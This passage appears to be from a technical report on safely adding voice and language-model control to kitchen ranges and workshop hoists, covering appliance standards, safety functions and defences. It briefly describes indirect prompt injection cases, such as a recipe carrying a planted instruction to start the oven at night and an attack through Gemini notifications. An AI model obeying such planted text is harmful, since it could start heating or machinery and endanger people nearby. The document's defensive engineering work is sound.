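In everyday use, the main drawback is that the system rejects an action if the permission has expired or a detail is missing. Waiting for a supervisor's approval can also take longer than all the computing. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping. "Off" on the range and "stop" on a workshop hoist need the same advance approval. The owner of a range would also lose some conveniences. For example, the oven couldn't preheat for guests listed on the calendar unless the owner had already set up that exact rule.

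### Separating reading from acting

A model that reads outside content can do little harm if it can't send commands and the system also limits what it can pass to components that can. Gemini's components were separate, but the attack still got through in the text that one passed to another. *From bits to atoms* (2026) advises against giving a language model direct control of motors and other actuators at all.

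Suppose a cook says "set the oven for this recipe". The range could handle the request like this:

1. The language layer turns the cook's words into a permission before anything opens the recipe: set the oven temperature, once, within two minutes.
2. A second model, with no access to any device, reads the recipe and fills in a number and a unit.
3. Ordinary code discards everything else, checks that the temperature is within the oven's limits, and labels it as coming from the recipe.
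4. The display shows "220 °C, from recipe", and the oven waits for a button press.

If the recipe contains a planted instruction to start the oven at three in the morning, no field can carry it. A planted temperature of 250 °C would still reach the display, so the attacker can at most propose a wrong number to someone standing at the oven. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) similarly allows a recipe to influence which ingredients a cooking assistant orders, but not which payment card it uses.

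Limiting commands to preset fields makes the range less flexible. It can't follow "turn it down when the top browns" unless the designer has added a field for that, and each new field gives an attacker something else to fill in. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), which presents a method for extracting only the needed data from outside content, describes the same tradeoff in tests on software assistants. Defences that let an assistant complete more tasks during an attack often let more of the attacks succeed too.

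### Confirming outside the conversation

Confirmation helps only if the attacker can't influence the question or the answer. In the notification attack, Gemini's check relied on a conversation that already contained the attacker's text. A button on the oven or a prompt on a locked phone avoids this problem, as long as ordinary code writes the prompt from the actual command. If the language model writes the prompt, planted text could make it describe a heating command as something harmless.

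Each confirmation requires the user to walk to the oven or look at the phone. To ask less often, the system could run each request twice, with and without the outside content, and ask only if the resulting actions differ, as Nassi and colleagues propose for assistants. "Thanks" on its own leads to no action, so the boiler command would trigger a question. However, this method doubles the computing and would still trigger a question for every recipe, since a recipe is supposed to change what the oven does.

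A monitor can catch some attacks that get past these defences. *AegisMCP* (2025) describes one for smart homes that detects suspicious actions, such as unlocking a door at night, rather than analysing the wording of prompts. It raises an alert in near real time, which might be soon enough for an oven but not for a hoist.

A simpler option for the hoist is not to read outside text at all. *CHAI* warns that this works only in very restricted settings, since a self-driving car, for example, has to respond to people directing traffic. The hoist's setting is very restricted, because it moves loads up and down on its operator's instructions and doesn't need a calendar.

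## Limiting household appliances with independent controls

Better recognition, clarifying questions and filters reduce the number of wrong requests that reach a kitchen range, but don't eliminate them. A separate, simpler control should therefore allow or block each request. When the language layer sends a request for 200 °C, this control closes the heating relay only if physical conditions are met, such as the oven door being closed and someone having enabled voice starts at the panel. It never processes the words, so a planted sentence can't change its rules. Lynk & Co's headlight update puts the same kind of control between the voice assistant and the lamps.

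Induction cooktops already have a similar control. Since 2017, UL 858, the US safety standard for household electric ranges, has allowed an induction unit to heat only with a suitable pan on it. According to *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018), a summary of the changes by the testing company Intertek, the unit must also switch off once the pan has been gone for more than 30 seconds, and the user must then restart it by hand. These requirements apply whether the unit was turned on by touch, phone or voice.

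Appliance standards distinguish operating controls, which run the appliance normally, from protective controls, which prevent hazards. In an oven, the thermostat that holds the temperature at 200 °C is an operating control, and the cut-out that disconnects the oven when it overheats is a protective control. The language layer may send requests to operating controls, but it should have no means of changing protective ones.

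### What separation requires

Making the check a separate program isn't enough if it runs on the same computer as the language layer, because a fault in one can disable the other even when nobody gives a command.

| Shared part | What could go wrong | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | A long calculation delays the check, or a crash stops it | Give the control its own small processor |
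| Memory | A bug in the language layer overwrites the maximum temperature | Keep the limits in memory that the language layer can't write to |
| Power | The speech processor draws too much current, and the control restarts in an unknown state | Use separate supplies, and relays that open when power fails |
| Updates | A faulty update to the language model replaces the check too | Use separate files, signing keys and release schedules |
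| Sensors | The language layer wrongly reports that the door is closed | Wire the door switch and panel buttons directly to the control |

The control should also be the only part that can operate the heating relays, and it should accept very few messages. Three might be enough for the example range: "set oven temperature" with a number and a duration, "start self-cleaning", and "off".

A single chip can hold both parts if its hardware divides the memory and processor time between them. This is cheaper, but the manufacturer then has to prove that the division holds. UL 858 gives manufacturers a reason to separate the parts physically, because they can skip one evaluation of the remote control's reliability if the circuit diagram makes it obvious that the remote control is independent of the protective controls. Intertek also lists an exception for communication modules, displays and similar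 parts that have no direct control over the appliance. A speech module that can only submit requests might qualify, though the test laboratory would have to agree.

Appliances need separate tests for low voltage, because electronics can behave unpredictably when the voltage drops but doesn't reach zero. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), an amendment to the general appliance standard IEC 60335-1, includes a test in which the tester lowers the voltage until the appliance stops responding, holds it about 10% below that level for a minute, and then restores it. The appliance must either continue from the same point in its cycle or wait for someone to restart it by hand, so an oven that was off before the test and turned on when the voltage returned would fail.

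If the relay's contacts weld together, the element keeps heating even when the control correctly switches the relay off. The same amendment includes a test that simulates this fault by bridging the relay contacts while the appliance runs. The range therefore needs a cut-out in the heating circuit that works without the relay or any software.

The electronics of the separate control can also malfunction. In 2016 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission published tests to help explain faults such as gas ovens turning on by themselves. Engineers repeatedly fired the burner igniters on three ranges during baking, broiling and self-cleaning to see whether electrical noise would disrupt the oven control. CPSC (2016) reports no unexpected behaviour, although a capacitor on one control board exceeded its temperature rating. Three ranges are far too few to rule out electrical noise as a cause.

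Over a product's life, separating the language layer from the heating control saves the most work on updates. UL added rules for remote updates of safety software in April 2025, and Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2025) says certified ranges must comply by August 2028. Reinstalling safety software counts as an update even if the software is unchanged. If a manufacturer ships the language layer and the heating control in one package, every improvement to the speech recogniser therefore becomes a safety update. The heating loads must be off during a safety update, and the safety functions must still work afterwards.

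The user must also authorise remote safety updates, but can do so once, for example when registering the range or downloading its app. A single authorisation is weak protection against a bad update three years later, so the tests before and after installation matter more.

### Control classes A, B and C

IEC 60730-1 is the general standard for automatic electrical controls, including those inside household appliances (Estonian edition, EVS 2022). It sorts control functions into three classes by how much the appliance's safety depends on them.

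| Class | Purpose | Example | Faults it must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety doesn't rely on it | Kitchen timer | None |
| B | Prevents an unsafe state | Oven temperature limiter | One |
| C | Prevents special hazards, such as an explosion | Gas burner control | A second one as well |

A class B function has to stay safe if, for example, one bit of its memory sticks or its clock runs at the wrong speed. Designers usually achieve this with regular self-tests or with two processors that check each other. The class applies to the function rather than the chip, so the same controller can have functions in different classes. Unlike the performance levels used for machines, the classes don't set a maximum failure rate.

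UL 858 applies control classes to individual actions at the range. Turning on a surface element takes at least two operations, such as pressing a knob and then turning it, and at least one must withstand a single fault. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2022) adds that once one element is on, both steps for the next may be class A. Starting self-cleaning also takes two operations. A single control that switches off the whole cooktop must be class B.

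A speech recogniser can mishear both a wake word and the command that follows it, even when the equipment has no fault. The class B step therefore has to happen outside the recogniser, even though the wake word and command might look like two operations.

For the example range, the language layer should be class A, meaning that safety does not depend on it. The control that grants permission should be class B. This design avoids the question of whether software that learned its behaviour from data could ever be certified for a higher class.

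### What UL 858 allows from a distance

UL (2013), which publishes the standard for household electric ranges, warned that outside devices controlling an appliance could adversely affect its operation. It then added Supplement SA, on smart ranges, which Intertek's *SUN* lists among the new parts of the standard's 16th edition. The latest revision, dated 2 July 2026, concerns steam cooking and a test for flammable materials. UL's *Standard for Household Electric Ranges* (2026) lists no changes to Supplement SA, so the earlier wording still applies.

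A remote signal must not disable a protective function, change its response or override it. It also must not weaken the locks and covers that keep people away from hot, live or moving parts. It may trigger an action that introduces no hazard, such as stopping a rotating part sooner.

Another rule is that remote control must not change the order of events so that a protective control has to act where an operating control normally would. For example, a voice command must not be able to hold an oven's heating on until the cut-out trips. The oven would not get dangerously hot while the cut-out worked, but it would be relying on its last protection for routine temperature control.

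The supplement also divides cooking into attended modes, during which somebody should be present, and unattended modes. Cooktop use and broiling with the door open are attended, and the supplement generally bars operating them remotely. Baking, steaming and broiling with the door closed are unattended, and the user may start them remotely after enabling remote operation at the range.

### How long permission lasts

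The rule on enabling remote operation changed in November 2017. Intertek prints the old and new wording together, with the deleted parts struck through. Plain-text copies lose the strikethrough, so the standard seems to require a button press within ten minutes while also allowing repeated remote starts.

The old text allowed remote operation in two ways. A user could program the oven remotely and then press a start button on the oven within ten minutes, or the program was cancelled. The user could also close the door, enable remote operation at the range and start the oven later from elsewhere. Opening the door before the oven started disabled remote operation, and closing it again did not restore it.

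Under the new text, the user enables remote operation once at the appliance and can then use it repeatedly, even after the door is opened or the appliance is used locally. The relettering of the later conditions from d, e and f to b, c and d confirms that this version was kept, because it leaves room for only one condition before them. The revised standard also requires a special warning in the manuals of ranges that don't disable remote operation when the door opens, a requirement that would make no sense under the old rule.

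UL 858 is considerably looser now that it no longer requires a button press at the oven for each start. The test plan for hostile sound assumed there would be a button press before anything heated up.

If the owner leaves remote operation on all year, all 876 false activations in the earlier example occur while the oven can start. Enabling it for only two hours a week reduces that number by about 99%, to about 10. Most false activations wouldn't contain a heating command anyway.

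The standard relies on the warning instead of the door rule. In one manual, Whirlpool warns owners that the appliance can be configured for remote operation at any time and tells them not to store flammable materials. The warning works only if it reaches everyone who might put something flammable, such as a pizza box, in the oven.

The example range should keep the old door rule voluntarily. The rule still allows the most useful case: a cook puts a casserole in the oven, closes the door, presses the enable button and starts the oven from work. It prevents people from remotely starting an oven that nobody has prepared, which would be convenient on the way home but could set fire to a forgotten tray.

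### The exception for induction cooktops

Some induction cooktops measure the temperature of the pan or the food and adjust their own power to hold a target. UL calls this closed-loop cooking. A revision of April 2022 allows remote control of it, under conditions that Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023) sets out:

- The user enables remote operation at the cooktop.
- The user switches on each surface unit by hand, in two steps.
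- Remote operation of a unit is unavailable while its own control is in the off position.
- The target can't exceed 316 °C (600 °F).
- The cooktop displays the active target, or an indicator that someone is operating it remotely.

The exception therefore lets a spoken command change the target of a burner that somebody has already turned on, but never turn a burner on.

The standard puts temperature regulation on these cooktops in class A, and temperature limiting in class B if the unit is rated at 350 watts or more. If part of the limiting circuit is outside the cooktop, such as a wireless sensor, the tester puts the sensor in the wrong place, sets the target to maximum and starts the unit. The system must detect the missing feedback and shut down within two minutes. This is a good test because someone could easily leave the probe in one pot and heat another.

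A separate test checks whether hot cooking oil ignites. According to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2024), coil elements run for 30 minutes and induction units for 15. For remote closed-loop cooking, the tester includes any external sensor or special pan that the manufacturer specifies. Probes meant only for liquids other than oil can be exempt if their instructions warn against flammable liquids, so this exemption also relies on a warning instead of a physical safeguard.

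The rules for switching off are less strict. A remote command may turn off the whole cooktop, whether or not someone is attending it, but the cooktop must confirm that it received and carried out the command. The command must also reset every element to off, so that none can start again without the usual two steps. A remote command may cancel unattended cooking in the oven as well.

Confirming that a command was carried out is harder than confirming that it arrived. If a relay has welded shut, the controller could report that an element is off while it is still heating. The example range should therefore measure the current to each element before it replies.

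### Remote operation in IEC 60335

Outside North America, manufacturers mostly follow the IEC 60335 series. The 2006 amendment defines remote operation as control by a command that someone can give while out of sight of the appliance, and it lists "sound controls" as one means. Voice control of a range fits this definition even if the cook usually stands in front of it, because someone can also give a command from the hallway.

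UL 858 is less explicit, since its supplement refers to external communication signals or data. A manufacturer could argue that a microphone built into the range, with all its software on board, is a local control like a knob. That argument is weak on safety grounds, because sound from a television could operate the voice control but not a knob.

IEC sets four main requirements for remote operation:

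| Clause | Requirement | Effect on the example range |
|---|---|---|
| 22.40 | A visible, accessible switch stops the appliance | A cook can stop the heating without speaking |
| 22.49 | The duration is set before the appliance can start | "Preheat the oven to 200" is incomplete |
| 22.50 | Controls on the appliance take priority over remote ones | A hand on the panel overrides a voice |
| 22.51 | The user enables remote operation by hand, and an indicator shows that it is on | A voice can't grant its own permission |

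The first, second and fourth requirements have exceptions for appliances that can run without causing a hazard, such as fans and refrigerators. The standard gives ovens as an example of an appliance that needs a set duration. Requiring a set duration limits the damage from a wrong command that nobody notices, which UL's conditions for remote baking don't do directly.

Priority for local controls needs careful design so that a knob left at "high" doesn't prevent a spoken "off" from working. Priority should mean that a person at the range can always overrule a remote command. After a spoken "off", UL's reset rule keeps the element from restarting just because the knob is still at "high".

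These clauses have changed since 2006, so a manufacturer should work from the current texts. The 2020 edition of IEC 60335-1 added requirements to guard against unauthorised access and transmission failures over public networks (IEC, 2020). IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025) amends that edition, updating its references to other standards, including IEC 60730-1.

The standard for ranges, hobs and ovens also has a new edition, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024), which adds requirements for remotely operated ovens and for induction hobs that regulate their own temperature. IEC recommends that countries adopt it 12 to 36 months after publication, so some may not do so until August 2027.

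The new edition treats a remote change to a hob's target setting as remote operation only if it takes effect without manual confirmation at the hob. If the user has to confirm it there, the signal counts only as remote communication, like a command to dim the display. Requiring confirmation closely matches the separation between request and permission, because the spoken command only requests a setting, which takes effect once the user accepts it by hand at the hob.

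### Matter's limits on cooktops

The smart-home protocol Matter builds some of these restrictions into its commands. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025) requires a cooktop to use a feature called OffOnly "due to safety requirements", which lets it accept commands to switch off but not on. The same applies to an individual cooking surface if it has an on/off function. If a hijacked language model sent an "on" command, the cooktop wouldn't carry it out.

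Some regions have stricter rules for cooktops that don't use induction. These rules allow remote users only to switch off the entire cooktop and read its temperature setting, mainly to help people who have left home with the cooktop on. A manufacturer can comply by not listing the individual burners in Matter.

If a user says "turn off the front left burner" but the range only has a command that turns off all four, the voice control system should explain this and ask whether to go ahead. If nobody answers, it should turn off all four burners, because the user may have already left the house and the worst likely result is that the food gets cold.

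Matter also requires cooking surfaces to use levels, such as "low" or "high", instead of degrees. The stated reasons are that a person usually judges the food and that a hot surface can't heat water in an open pot past its boiling point. Levels also help voice control by removing any confusion between Celsius and Fahrenheit. However, Matter can't send a target of 180 °C to a closed-loop cooking surface, which UL would allow. A manufacturer that wants this feature would have to use its own interface.

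Ovens have fewer restrictions. Matter lets an oven limit what users can change remotely where local rules require it, but has no general ban on starting an oven remotely.

A limit in Matter protects the range only from commands that arrive through Matter. Many appliances also accept commands through the manufacturer's own service. According to LG's developer page *Cooktop*, outside programs can change the burner level on certain models. They can read whether remote control is enabled but, rightly, can't enable it themselves. The final check still has to be in the range, because every command reaches it regardless of the route.

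### Four commands at the range

Suppose the example range has ordinary electric elements, is sold in the United States and has a self-cleaning mode that heats the oven above 350 °C. It complies with UL 858 and uses both the old rule that opening the door cancels permission and IEC's set duration with a maximum of three hours.

| Spoken command | UL 858 | Matter | Example range |
|---|---|---|---|
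| "Preheat the oven to 200" | Allowed if enabled at the range | Allowed, subject to local rules | Starts after four checks |
| "Turn on the front left burner" | Barred | Switching on barred | Refuses and points to the knob |
| "Start self-cleaning" | Allowed after two settings at the range | No specific limit | Starts only with the door locked |
| "Turn everything off" | Allowed, with confirmation from the cooktop | Allowed for the cooktop | Switches off and checks the current |

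When a user gives the command "Preheat the oven to 200", the language layer finds an oven, a number and a unit, but no duration. It prompts the user for one, and the user says an hour. The control then checks that remote operation is enabled, that the door has stayed closed since it was enabled, that 200 °C is within the 250 °C limit and that an hour is within the maximum duration. If all four conditions hold, the control closes the relay. If permission for remote operation has lapsed, the range prompts the user to press the button on the panel.

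The control would accept a misheard 250 °C just as readily, so the range still needs to repeat the temperature to the user.

If a user says "Turn on the front left burner," the range replies that the user has to turn the knob. The control has no message for turning on a burner, so no wording of the request can do it. This also resolves the earlier ambiguity about which front burner the user meant, because the person at the knob chooses the burner and can see whether a chopping board is lying on it. Most users lose little, since they have to bring a pan to the range anyway. People who can't easily turn a knob lose more and would need another local control within reach.

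UL requires the user to select self-cleaning and enable remote mode at the range. The door must lock as soon as the user selects self-cleaning, before any remote start is possible. A voice command can then control only when the cycle begins. If the recogniser mistook another sentence for "start self-cleaning", nothing would happen unless someone had already prepared the oven.

The command "turn everything off" needs no permission, and the control accepts it in every state. The control opens the relays for the oven and all four elements, clears their settings, and leaves the cooling fan running. It then measures the current. If an element still draws power, the range sounds an alarm and tells the user to switch the range off at the circuit breaker. A second relay in series would be better, because it could disconnect the element even if the user had left.

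The off command should also work if the language layer fails after sending it. The control therefore finishes the sequence without waiting for further messages.

### Hazards that remain

These rules concern how heating starts, so they do little about a pan left on the hob. A cook may turn the knob properly, then go to answer the door and forget the oil. Voice control can help by letting the cook switch the hob off from another room, but only if the cook remembers. The pan check on an induction unit does not stop the heating either, because the pan is still there.

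The protection has to come from limiting the temperature. In *Comments on November 21, 2014 Preliminary Review Topic* (2015), CPSC technical staff strongly supported adding requirements to UL 858 to reduce the chance of food overheating and catching fire. The resulting oil test covers coil and induction units, so a manufacturer using another type of element should check whether that element needs its own temperature limiter.

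A legitimate command can also be unsafe because of when it is given. Suppose one member of a household enables remote operation on a range that follows UL's current minimum. Months later, another puts a plastic tray in the oven to clear the worktop. The first then says "preheat the oven to 200" from upstairs. The recogniser transcribes the command correctly, the speaker is authorised, the door is closed and the temperature is within limits, so every check passes and the tray melts or burns. The old door rule would have prevented this, because opening the door to put the tray in would have cancelled the permission for remote operation.

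The door rule doesn't help if the user presses the enable button without looking inside. It also doesn't protect against items on top of the range, such as a tea towel left over the oven vent. In 2006, the IEC noted that people may put flammable material on heating appliances that then start unexpectedly.

Self-cleaning has a similar gap. The door lock keeps people away from the heat, but it also locks in any baking tray that someone forgot to take out. The range could require the user to confirm at the panel that the oven is empty, although people will sometimes press that button out of habit too.

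On a closed-loop induction cooktop, one person's remote command may endanger another person who is cooking. Suppose a pan of oil is at 120 °C and someone in another room asks for 300 °C. UL's conditions allow the change because the burner is on, remote operation is enabled and the target is below 316 °C. Only an indicator warns the cook. A manufacturer could reasonably let voice commands lower the temperature freely but require a press at the cooktop to raise it.

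Another gap is that IEC's standard for ranges generally doesn't take account of children playing with the appliance. A child too small to reach the panel can still say "preheat the oven". If the permission expires after each use and its button is out of the child's reach, the command does nothing, but a range that stays enabled all year will respond to the child as it would to anyone else.

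## Limiting industrial machines with safety functions

The example range can block heating commands until someone has prepared the oven, but the workshop hoist can't block commands as often because it has to move heavy loads while people work beside them. Its safety functions therefore have to both prevent wrong movements and stop any that have already begun.

### How often the safety function has to act

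With a threshold that rejects 8% of commands, the hoist's language layer still causes 0.0015 hazardous wrong actions an hour, or three a year if the hoist is on duty for 2,000 hours a year. These figures, like all the hoist's figures below, are illustrative assumptions. Each hazardous wrong action is a demand, which a white paper from NTNU, the Norwegian technical university, describes as a state or event that requires a safety function to respond.

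IEC 61508 counts a safety function's failures per demand if it acts no more than once a year, and per hour if it acts more often. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that the second case is called high demand mode. The function that protects people from the hoist's load acts more than once a year, so it must meet the limit for performance level d on its own, with fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, however good the recogniser is.

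This may seem harsh, but a safety function can fail without anyone noticing, for example when a relay's contacts weld together. Nothing happens until the next demand, which at three a year comes after about 667 hours of use. If nobody tests the function in the meantime, the average time to a dangerous event is the sum of the two waits:

*average hours to a dangerous event = 1/λ + 1/d*

Here λ is the function's dangerous failures per hour and d is the number of demands per hour.

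| Design | Wait for the function to fail | Wait for the next demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function at the limit of level d | 1,000,000 hours | 667 hours | 1,000,667 hours |
| Same function, ten times fewer speech errors | 1,000,000 hours | 6,667 hours | 1,006,667 hours |
| Function ten times more reliable, same speech errors | 10,000,000 hours | 667 hours | 10,000,667 hours |

Making the safety function ten times more reliable lengthens the time until the dangerous event almost tenfold, whereas a tenfold reduction in speech errors lengthens it by 0.6%. According to the chip maker Analog Devices, the rate of hazardous events can't exceed the rate at which the safety function fails dangerously without detection. For a manufacturer with 1,000 such hoists in use, a safety function at the limit of level d means about two dangerous events a year.

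Speech errors matter more when the safety function is tested regularly. If someone checks the function every eight hours of use, a failure goes undetected for four hours on average, and the chance of a demand in those four hours is only 0.6%. Fewer speech errors would then reduce that chance in proportion. The daily check takes little effort and is well worth doing, but it only helps on machines that have a safety function.

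Correctly recognised commands can also place demands on the safety function, for example when an operator says "down" while a colleague is walking under the load. If someone walks under the load four times a shift, that adds up to 1,000 times in a year of 250 shifts. If the load is coming down on only one in a hundred of those occasions, the function has to act ten times a year even without speech errors. The strictest threshold considered earlier would cut the language layer's own demands to 0.9 a year, just under the limit of one a year for low demand mode, but these other demands would keep the hoist in high demand mode. Better recognition mainly makes the hoist more convenient to use, because operators repeat fewer commands and the safety functions interrupt them less often.

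### What each function does with a wrong command

Suppose the operator says "up a bit" and the language layer sends "down". The outcome depends on which safety functions the hoist has.

| Safety function | What happens | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-to-run buttons | The load doesn't move, because only a hand on a button can choose the direction | Pressing the wrong button |
| Three-position enabling switch | Without a grip, nothing; with one, the load comes down until the operator lets go or clenches | People the operator can't see |
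| Speed limit | The load comes down slowly | The load still comes down |
| Guarded zone | The load stays where it is while anyone is inside | An operator who must guide the load by hand |
| Load sensor | The load stops after touching something | The first contact |
| Monitor with a fallback controller | The load slows and stops above a set height | Obstacles above that height |

A hold-to-run control moves the machine only while someone holds it. If a hoist has such buttons for up and down, speech can set only the speed or the distance, so a misheard direction has no effect. This is very safe, but the operator gains little from also being able to say the direction while holding the button for it.

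An enabling device fits voice control better. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2020) defines it as a manually operated device that works with a separate start control and allows the machine to operate only while someone keeps it actuated. The spoken command can be the start control, so a spoken request also needs permission given by hand, as with the range. A three-position switch closes its contact only when half pressed. Releasing the switch or squeezing it fully opens the contact, which matters because a frightened person may do either. Opening the contact stops the machine and prevents a new start. The standard's examples include a hoist controller.

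The switch occupies a hand, although voice control was added to keep the operator's hands free. A foot-operated version, which the same standard mentions, leaves both hands free but requires the operator to stay at the pedal. In either case, the operator has to see the danger. The machine-guard maker Axelent advises that anyone starting a movement that could endanger others needs a clear view of the hazard zone.

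The load's speed determines whether the switch stops it in time. If the operator takes 0.5 seconds to react and the brake another 0.1, a load moving at 8 metres a minute comes down 8 centimetres before it stops, enough to hit a hand 5 centimetres below it. A limit of 2 metres a minute reduces this distance to 2 centimetres. But lowering a load by two metres would then take a minute instead of 15 seconds, so the limit should apply only when someone is close.

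Limiting the motor's force helps less on a hoist than on a robot arm. Gravity pulls the load down and the motor only holds it back, so a weaker motor doesn't reduce how hard a 500 kg load presses on something beneath it. Measuring the weight on the hook is more useful. If the reading drops from 500 to 480 kg during lowering, something is holding up part of the load and the hoist should stop, though a hand under the load would already be bearing 20 kg. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of its proposal for the EU Machinery Regulation, lists devices that monitor load and movement in lifting machinery as safety components.

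The load sensor also solves the problem of the lifting magnet, the worst hazard in the table. An interlock can keep the magnet on, regardless of any command, until the hook carries almost no weight besides the magnet's. The hook would also be unloaded if a plate were balanced on the edge of a bench, so the interlock should check the height too.

A guarded zone uses a light curtain or a floor scanner to detect people. It gives the strongest protection of these functions because it works before contact and doesn't depend on the operator's attention. It can't be the only function because some loads need a person beside them to guide them into place. The example hoist therefore has two modes. While the zone is empty, speech alone can move the load at full speed. When anyone is inside, the load moves only with the enabling switch half pressed, and no faster than 2 metres a minute. The zone sensor,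 switch, speed limit and brake together must meet level d, and the language layer cannot change the mode.

### Falling back to a simple controller

A monitor can let complicated software run the machine as long as it stays well within its limits, and hand over to a simple, proven controller when it gets close to one. The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the violation. For a load moving at speed v, with a delay t before braking and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

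*v × t + v²/(2a)*

A load descending at 0.133 metres a second travels about 4.4 centimetres before it stops, given a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. If the load must stay at least 50 centimetres above a bench, the monitor has to take over at 54.4 centimetres, plus a margin for errors in measuring the height. The operator then resets the hoist by hand, because a faulty language layer could otherwise keep driving the load back to the limit.

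For a hoist, the simple controller may be little more than a brake. Fallback control is more valuable where stopping is dangerous. If a language model runs a building's heating in winter, switching it off could freeze the pipes, so the fallback should be an ordinary thermostat.

In this design, the monitor, its sensors and the simple controller need a performance level, but the language layer does not. A monitor with wide margins will interrupt many harmless movements, and a manufacturer that receives complaints may be tempted to shrink the margins. Improving recognition is a safer way to reduce the interruptions.

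### Whether "stop" can be an emergency stop

Operators will shout "stop" whether or not the manufacturer has planned for it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the text of ISO 13850, defines an emergency stop device as a "manually actuated control device". According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the actuators it allows include a palm-operated button, a wire, a bar, a handle and an uncovered foot pedal. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, refers designers to ISO 13850 for the stop function and to IEC 60947-5-5 for the device (IEC, 2016). According to iTeh Standards (2026), the 2026 edition of IEC 60947-5-5 still covers manually operated devices that latch mechanically. Hoist manufacturers should also check IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the version of IEC 60204 for hoists.

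A spoken command fails the definition, and it would also struggle with some of ISO 13850's other requirements.

| Requirement | Spoken "stop" |
|---|---|
| A single human action starts it | Met, unless a wake word has to come first |
| It works at all times | Not met if a grinder is running or the headset is flat |
| It overrides every other function | Possible |
| It stays engaged until someone resets it by hand | Possible with a separate latch |
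| Resetting it doesn't restart the machine | Possible |

European authorities have applied the requirement of constant availability strictly. Some small drilling machines have a hinged flap with a red button that presses the ordinary stop button underneath. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) rejects this flap as an emergency stop because someone could leave it open. By the same reasoning, a headset that an operator can leave on the bench would not qualify. The paper also excludes light curtains, mats and laser scanners, which are protective devices that a machine needs in addition to its emergency stop.

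Reliability is a further obstacle. The sensor maker Leuze advises that an emergency stop function should reach at least level c, which allows up to 3 dangerous failures in a million hours. If the operator needs an emergency stop ten times in a 2,000-hour working year and the recogniser misses 1% of the shouts, that is 50 failures in a million hours, about 17 times the limit. If it misses 30% because of noise from the grinder, the rate is 500 times the limit.

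### What a spoken "stop" can add

A spoken stop can still be fast enough to help. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) presents a voice interface for a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm, whose users often can't reach over to stop it. A cloud-based language model turns requests into function calls, and ordinary code checks each call before the arm moves. A separate small detector on a laptop listens constantly for "stop" and signals the arm's controller directly, without a wake word, network connection or language model.

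The arm stopped on all 20 commands, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds from the end of the word to the last movement. In that time the hoist's load would come down 3 centimetres, compared with 20 centimetres if the command went through the full language layer. However, a brake holding 500 kg may be slower than a light arm's motors. With only 20 trials, the true share of missed stops could be as high as about 14%. The speakers were lab members, and Xiao and Cossovich don't report how often the detector stopped the arm by mistake.

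The detector should react to anything that might be "stop", because a missed stop costs far more than a false one. If one missed stop in ten injures someone, and an injury costs €100,000 as assumed earlier, a missed stop costs €10,000 on average. That is as much as 100,000 false stops that each waste €0.10 of the operator's time. But people will switch off a detector that interrupts them every few minutes, and a false stop can make a heavy load swing.

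The hoist should therefore have a spoken stop in addition to the red button, with its own detector and its own connection to the ordinary stop circuit. The detector can only stop the load, and its failure can't disable the button. The spoken stop mainly helps an operator who has both hands on a load and would otherwise need a second or two to reach the button. The risk assessment should not count it as a risk reduction.

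ISO 13850 requires that people be able to press the emergency stop button without first considering the consequences, so the hoist's brake must close and the magnet must stay on. Under the standard, brakes and magnetic chucks may need to keep working after a stop. The stop also must not interfere with the release of trapped people. If the load is on someone's foot, the operator needs a manual control that can raise it.

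### Letting the language model judge safety

A designer might ask the language model to refuse dangerous commands instead of adding sensors and switches. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tests this approach with commands such as "set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is acceptable while a light curtain is clear but dangerous while someone is interrupting the beam. Each of its 15 test pairs gives the same command in two machine states that require opposite answers, and a model passes a pair only if it gets both right.

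A model that receives only the command can't pass a pair except by luck, because the command is the same in both cases. One model allowed everything and scored 34% accuracy, while another refused everything and scored 66%, because about two-thirds of the test cases were unsafe. Giving the models the machine's rules didn't help. Once they also received the sensor values, they passed 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs.

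These were small open models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and the best current ones would probably do better. But a program that applied the rules directly passed all 15 pairs. Taukoor and colleagues point out that this isn't independent proof of safety, because the same rules defined the right answers. It does show that once the sensor values are available, the designer doesn't need a model to compare them with the rules. The test also used clean, current values. A stale reading would cause errors in both a model and a program, and someone can break the light beam just after the check, so the hoist's zone sensor has to keep working throughout the movement.

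In December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. They collaborated on it with other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they may be unreliable and can invent false information.

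For the hoist, working out what "down a bit" means isn't a safety decision, but deciding whether the floor below is clear is one. The guidance is addressed to operators of critical infrastructure and isn't binding, and it rests on the agencies' judgement and not on new tests. Its advice on failsafes is still useful for a workshop:

- Make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control.
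- Set thresholds at which the system abandons the AI, for example when its performance drops.
- Plan in advance how to bypass or replace the AI after a failure.
- Limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The hoist's operator can approve a movement before it starts but may not react in time to stop a wrong one. The agencies expect operators who depend on AI to lose their manual skills, so a workshop should have people use the hand controls regularly, not only when the headset breaks.

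### How much authority language models have had so far

Heating and ventilation is a good source of experience because buildings have many sensors and mostly slow processes. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies and classifies them by how much responsibility each gave the model. The last column applies the review's levels of responsibility to the hoist.

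| Level | What the model does | Equivalent on the hoist |
|---|---|---|
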